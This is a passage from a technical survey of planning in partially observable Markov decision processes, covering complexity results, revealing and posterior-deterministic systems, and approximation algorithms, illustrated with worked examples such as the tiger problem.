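|---|---|---|---|
| Always the state | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | Not applicable |
| Nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete | Not applicable |
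| The state or nothing, same probability everywhere | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| The state or nothing, probability depends on the state | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Sometimes the state, sometimes other signals | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

With several environments, an agent that always sees the state faces a harder problem than one that sees nothing, unless NP and PSPACE are equal. By the min-max theorem, the best reward an agent can guarantee across the environments equals the best it can get when an opponent draws the environment from the least favourable probability distribution. For an agent that sees nothing, the environment is then just another hidden part of the state, and the best reply is still a fixed sequence of actions. An optimal policy therefore draws at random from at most as many sequences as there are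 environments, and an algorithm can guess these sequences and compute their probabilities with a linear program. An agent that sees the state can learn about the hidden environment from the moves it observes, so its best reply may depend on the whole history.

The NP result in the last column holds because the algorithm needs to solve only the worst environment. If the environments differ only in one revelation probability that applies to every state, the worst is the one that reveals the state least often.

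Limiting the agent's memory can make planning harder. For an agent that sees nothing and uses a controller whose rules may change over time, the problem is NP-complete if the controller has at least as many memory nodes as there are environments, because it can then store which sequence it drew. If the number of memory nodes is limited to any fixed fraction, less than one, of the number of environments, the problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals.

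### How realistic the assumption is

Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie give a practical example in which each variable of a system has its own sensor, which reports either the exact value or nothing. If the sensors fail independently, there is a positive probability that they all work at once, which makes the system revealing. With ten sensors that each work 90% of the time, a complete report arrives in about 35% of steps. If each works half the time, a complete report arrives on average once every 1,024 steps. A designer could also use their algorithm to decide whether better sensors are worth the price, by comparing the best long-run averages with and without them.

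But the reports must be exact. In the original tiger problem, which has two doors, the signals never reveal the state with certainty. In the version used by Belly and colleagues, listening gives the right hint with probability 0.80, the wrong hint with probability 0.15 and a certain answer with probability 0.05. The agent can therefore listen until it gets the certain answer, which takes 20 attempts on average, and then open the correct door without risk.

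Belly and colleagues conjecture that revelation is common in practice, with visible resets as their main example, but they leave the evidence to future work. Visible resets provide only weak revelation, which is not enough to approximate the probability of reaching a goal. An analyst who wants a guaranteed approximation needs sensors that can show the exact state in the middle of a run.

Belly and colleagues suggest simplifying an arbitrary POMDP by adding a small chance that the state is revealed at every step. Extra information never makes the agent do worse, so if no policy succeeds almost surely in the modified POMDP, none does in the original. For the same reason, the value of the modified POMDP is an upper bound on the value of the original.

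How tight this bound is depends on whether the agent can wait. Suppose it takes one step and must then open one of two doors, with a trap behind the wrong one. The true value is ½. A revelation probability of 0.01 raises it to 0.505, while an agent that always sees the state always succeeds. But for the automaton with $x = ½$, the agent can keep waiting for revelations, so the bound is 1, twice the true value, for any positive revelation probability, however small.

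## Systems whose uncertainty never spreads, 2026

In 2026, Fijalkow and colleagues studied systems in which the agent may never learn the exact state, but if it does, it knows the state from then on. They proved that an algorithm can approximate, to any tolerance, the highest probability of reaching a goal in every such system. In a revealing system, by contrast, the agent can learn the exact state at one step and lose track of it at the next.

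A POMDP is posterior-deterministic if each combination of a state, an action and an observation allows at most one next state. Transitions may still be random, but an agent that knows the current state can work out the next one from its action and what it observes.

In these systems, the belief support never grows in size, because each state in it has at most one successor for a given action and observation. Three possible states therefore lead to at most three, and all the uncertainty comes from the initial belief. The number of beliefs can still be infinite. In the two-door problem with a trap behind the wrong door, the support stays at {left, right} however often the agent looks, but each larger lead of one signal over the other gives a new belief.

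### Which systems qualify

The class contains several older ones, which differ in where the randomness enters:

| Class | Next state | Observation | Reachable beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic POMDPs | Fixed by state and action | Fixed by state and action | Finitely many |
| Quasi-deterministic POMDPs | Fixed by state and action | Random | Possibly infinitely many |
| Multiple-environment MDPs with a prior | Random but visible, while a hidden environment never changes | The visible state | Possibly infinitely many |
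| Posterior-deterministic POMDPs | Fixed by state, action and observation | Random | Possibly infinitely many |

Mastermind is deterministic because the code stays the same and, for a given code, each guess always gets the same feedback. The two-door problem with a trap is quasi-deterministic because looking gives a random signal but leaves the goal where it is.

The original two-door problem is outside the class. When the agent opens the wrong door, it learns where the goal was, but the goal then moves to a random side, so the support grows from one state to two. The tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues also restarts after each opened door. It is in the class only in its episodic version, where opening a door ends the run.

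For a verifier, the distinction is between secrets that stay fixed and secrets that change. The class includes an intruder who must discover which of five configurations a network uses but can see everything else. If the network switches configurations at random and unseen, an intruder who knew the old one becomes uncertain again, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Some systems outside the class are easy for other reasons. For example, if the agent sees every state after a fixed delay, the natural POMDP formulation is usually not posterior-deterministic, but the problem reduces to a fully observable MDP.

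Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, characterised the same class through entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the agent knows the state. They proved that a POMDP belongs to the class exactly when no action, from any belief, increases the entropy on average. The machine with a hidden fault, from the discussion of safety, does not meet this condition. If the agent knows that the machine is faulty and then sees no breakdown, the machine is equally likely to have repaired itself or to have stayed faulty, so the entropy rises from 0 to 1 bit. An algorithm can test membership in polynomial time by checking every combination of state, action and observation, which avoids having to check the entropy condition for infinitely many beliefs.

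### A fixed but unknown environment

In a multiple-environment MDP, the agent always sees the state but does not know which of several environments it faces. Jean-François Raskin and Ocan Sankur introduced the model in 2014 for an agent that must do well even in the worst environment. Adding a known prior probability for each environment turns the model into an ordinary POMDP. Researchers have used such models for wildlife management, medical decisions under uncertain parameters, and recommendation systems.

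Bordais and Raskin illustrate the prior with a card game. A deck has two copies of one card and one copy of the other. The player draws cards, putting each one back, and eventually guesses which card is the duplicate. Suppose the prior gives card 2 a ¾ probability of being the duplicate. Drawing card 2 raises this to 6/7, and drawing card 1 lowers it to 3/5. Drawing card 1 makes the player less certain, increasing the entropy from 0.81 to 0.97 bits. Averaged over both possible draws, the entropy falls to 0.75 bits.

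Their algorithm eliminates environments. It follows the game through the informative moves, those whose probabilities differ between environments. When the belief in an environment falls below a small threshold, the algorithm transfers that probability to another environment and continues with one fewer. When only one remains, it solves an ordinary MDP. They also prove that the algorithm has to follow only a limited number of informative moves, because after that many, the belief in some environment has very probably fallen below the threshold at some point.

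The result carries over to the worst case because the best guarantee across all environments equals the best result under the least favourable prior, as it does with a deadline. In a variant of the card game, one deck has three copies of card 1 and two of card 2, and the other has one copy of card 1 and three of card 2. The player sees one card and must name the more common one. Naming the card just seen wins with probability 0.6 with the first deck and 0.75 with the second. A player who names card 1 with probability 3/23 after seeing card 2, and otherwise names the card just seen, wins with probability 15/23 (about 0.652) with either deck. The least favourable prior also gives the first deck probability 15/23. The paper gives 2/3 for the guarantee and 5/6 for the prior. These values do not fit these decks, since under a prior of 5/6 the player could win with probability 5/6 by always naming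 card 1, but the discrepancy does not affect the theorem.

### A tree of beliefs with three extra rules

The algorithm of Fijalkow and colleagues covers the whole class. It starts from the initial belief and builds a tree, branching first over actions and then over observations. As in the safety algorithm, unresolved branches count as failures in one bound and as successes in the other. Here the upper bound may stay too high for two reasons:

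- The agent may be able to wait forever in a set of recurring belief supports.
- An observation that would settle the state may remain possible at every step and never arrive.

The algorithm removes both obstacles. It treats each belief in the tree by the first of these rules that applies:

1. **Stop** if the agent is certain that it has reached the goal or a trap.
2. **Cut** any state whose probability is below a threshold $\theta$.
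3. **Split** the belief into parts if the agent can learn, while waiting safely, which part contains the true state.
4. **Exit** if the agent can wait safely but learns nothing by doing so. The tree then branches over the ways of leaving.
5. **Branch** over all actions otherwise.

A variant of the two doors shows why cuts matter. The agent has a detector that sounds with probability ½ at each use if the goal is on the right, and never sounds if it is on the left. If the goal is on the right, opening the right door always reaches it. The left door can jam, so when the goal is on the left, opening that door succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise ends in the trap. By using the detector repeatedly, the agent can do almost as well as if it knew the side, so the value is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.8.

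If the goal is on the left, the detector stays silent forever. After $k$ silent attempts, the probability of "right" is

$$\frac{1}{2^k+1},$$

which never reaches 0. An ordinary tree therefore always contains an unresolved silent branch with probability above ½, and the upper bound stays at 1.

For a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a model with $n$ states, the algorithm uses the threshold $\theta = \varepsilon/(2n)$. This model has four states (left, right, goal and trap), so a tolerance of 0.1 gives $\theta = 0.0125$. After six silent attempts, "right" still has probability 1/65, or 0.015. After seven, its probability is 1/129, or 0.008, so the algorithm cuts it. Only "left" remains, so the agent opens that door and the branch ends. The lower bound is now 0.796. Adding $\theta$ for each of the two initially possible positions gives an upper bound of 0.821.

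A cut resembles the belief clipping of 2022, whose losses could compound without limit when a run passed through many clips. Here supports never grow, so each cut makes the support permanently smaller, and the total loss from cuts along one branch is at most $n\theta = \varepsilon/2$.

### Places where the agent can wait

The split and exit rules apply to what Fijalkow and colleagues call support end components. A support end component is a set of belief supports, with some allowed actions for each, in which the agent can stay forever and get from any support to any other. Asadi and colleagues used the same regions for long-run averages in revealing systems.

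In a posterior-deterministic system, all the supports in such a component have the same size, because the agent can never return from a smaller support to a larger one. So while the agent stays inside the component, no observation rules out a state and no two possible states merge. Each step replaces every possible state with one successor, and observations can change only the states' relative probabilities.

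Two cases remain. In the first, the agent can reach a point while waiting where some observation is more likely from one candidate than from another. In the second, every observation is always equally likely from all the candidates.

**Waiting teaches the agent something.** At the two doors with a trap, the agent can look until it is as confident as it likes. The algorithm therefore treats the position as known and splits the belief. In general, it groups together the candidates that no observation inside the component can tell apart. If $C$ ranges over these groups and $b_C$ is the belief restricted to group $C$ and rescaled, then

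$$V(b) = \sum_C b(C)\,V(b_C).$$

Giving the agent this kind of hint made belief grids overestimate the value. A split still gives an exact result because the agent can obtain the hint by itself, with arbitrarily small error and without reducing its chance of success.

**The agent learns nothing by waiting.** Suppose a prize is under one of three cups, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The agent can rotate the cups or lift the first one, and lifting the wrong cup loses. Rotating produces only three beliefs, each with the same three probabilities in a different order. In general, waiting only reassigns the same probabilities to different states, so the agent can reach at most $n!$ beliefs this way in a model with $n$ states. To reach the goal, the agent must eventually take an action that leaves the component, so the value is that of the best exit. For the cups, the tree needs three branches,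 one for each rotation, and the best has value 0.5. An ordinary tree would also contain branches in which the agent rotates the cups forever.

### The tiger problem, step by step

In the two-door example with a trap, which is the episodic tiger problem with success probabilities in place of rewards, the tolerance is again 0.1. The algorithm gives each support a rank to measure what is still unknown. Goal and trap have rank 0. Every other support ranks above all smaller supports, and above any support that the agent can reach from it but cannot return from. Here {left} and {right} have rank 1, and {left, right} has rank 2. An unresolved belief contributes its rank times its probability to this measure, which is always at least as much as the agent could still gain.

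| Depth | What the algorithm adds | Lower bound | Unknown part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The initial belief, ½ for each side | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | A split into "left" and "right", with weight ½ each | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | For each side, the exits "open left" and "open right" | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | The results, goal or trap | 1 | 0 |

The tree has eleven nodes and gives the exact value, 1, although no policy attains it.

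If the signals are correct only half the time, they are equally likely from both sides, so the exit rule applies at once. The agent opens a door from the initial belief, and the value is ½. This algorithm distinguishes the two versions, unlike those that use only supports, because it compares the observation probabilities inside the component.

The algorithm builds the same eleven-node tree whether signals are correct 51% or 85% of the time. At 51%, an agent that wants to succeed with probability 0.99 must wait for a lead of 115 signals, which takes about 5,600 looks on average. The size of the tree is therefore a poor guide to how long a good policy takes.

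### Why waiting is enough to learn

The proof of the split rule follows the probability that the agent assigns to each possible starting state while it chooses allowed actions at random. By Bayes' rule, the expected value of this probability after the next step equals its current value. At the doors, a belief of 0.85 rises to 0.970 with probability 0.745 and drops to 0.5 otherwise, and

$$0.745\times 0.970 + 0.255\times 0.5 \approx 0.85.$$

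A sequence with this property is a martingale. Joseph Doob proved that a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges with probability 1.

It remains to show that only one group keeps a positive probability in the limit. When some observation can tell two starting states apart, each observation multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by a factor. At the doors, this factor is 17/3 after "left" and 3/17 after "right". If both probabilities had positive limits, the ratio would also converge to a positive limit, so the factors would have to approach 1. A finite model has only finitely many possible factors, so from some step on they would all have to equal 1. But with probability 1, an agent that acts at random inside the component receives infinitely many observations that change this ratio, so one of the two limits must be 0.

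The agent's belief thus concentrates on a single group, which is group $C$ with probability $b(C)$, the agent's initial belief in that group. The belief's value cannot rise on average, so the initial value is at least the weighted sum in the split rule. It is also at most that sum, because knowing the group cannot make the agent do worse.

The argument works only if each starting state has exactly one successor at every step. In the automaton behind the value-one problem, the action *check* sends a known state to either L or R, and the agent cannot observe which. The agent therefore becomes uncertain again in every round, and nothing it learned about the starting state helps.

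### Why the algorithm stops

Each cut and each split reduces the number of candidates, so a branch of the tree can contain at most $n-1$ cuts and splits in total. The number of exits is harder to bound, because a run may leave a component, return to it and leave again any number of times.

Fijalkow and colleagues deal with this by fixing one action wherever the agent has a choice. They show that within $N = 2^{n+1}$ levels the tree must then contain a cut, a split or a resolved leaf, and that this node carries at least a fixed share of the probability. Otherwise, the chosen actions would keep the agent in a closed set of supports. That set would be a support end component containing an action that the algorithm had counted as an exit from the largest one, which is a contradiction. Every further $N+1$ levels therefore shrink the unknown part by at least a fixed factor.

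With $p$ for the smallest positive probability in the model, the factor is $1-c$, where

$$c = \frac{(p\,\theta)^N}{2^n}.$$

The resulting bound on the depth is far larger than necessary. For the tiger problem with $p = 0.15$ and a tolerance of 0.1, it is about $6\times 10^{90}$ levels, although three are enough.

### Running time and open questions

The depth can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the model, and the tree is exponentially larger than its depth. Fijalkow and colleagues conclude that triply exponential time is enough to decide whether the value is at least $\lambda+\varepsilon$ or below $\lambda$, given that one of the two holds. They know of no matching lower bound.

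A better bound follows from the work of Bordais and Raskin, who show how to convert any posterior-deterministic POMDP with a visible goal into a multiple-environment MDP of at most exponential size. One way is to treat the unknown starting state as the environment. The visible state then records where the system would be now for each possible start. This record may take exponentially many values, but there are at most $n$ environments and the probabilities do not change. Their algorithm needs memory polynomial in the number of visible states and at most exponential in the length of the probabilities. Exponential memory, and hence doubly exponential time, is therefore enough for the whole class. Neither paper states this bound, and neither cites the other.

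The conversion also covers some requirements on infinite runs, which Fijalkow and colleagues leave to future work. It works for the priority-based requirements of the previous section if the agent can see the priorities. It also makes the value-one problem decidable. For multiple-environment MDPs, that problem is PSPACE-complete, but it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of environments is fixed. Approximating values other than 1 is harder. Bordais and Raskin prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this unless P = NP, even with two environments and a simple encoding of the probabilities.

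The approximation result lets a verifier decide any threshold that differs from the value. If the best attack on a posterior-deterministic system succeeds with probability 0.08 and the limit is 0.1, the upper bound eventually falls below 0.1, which proves that the system is within the limit. No method can guarantee this for general POMDPs. Neither paper determines whether an algorithm could also decide the case where the value equals the limit exactly.

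The new algorithm does not handle expected costs either. When every step has a positive cost, the 2014 method already approximates the least expected cost for every POMDP, not only those in the class.

Fijalkow and colleagues report no implementation, but an easier question has been tested in practice for part of this class of systems. In *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023), van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges built an algorithm that decides whether a single policy reaches the goal almost surely in every environment. It outperformed general POMDP methods on a broad set of benchmarks. Its answers also hold under any prior that gives every environment a positive probability, because a policy reaches the goal almost surely under such a prior only if it does so in each environment.
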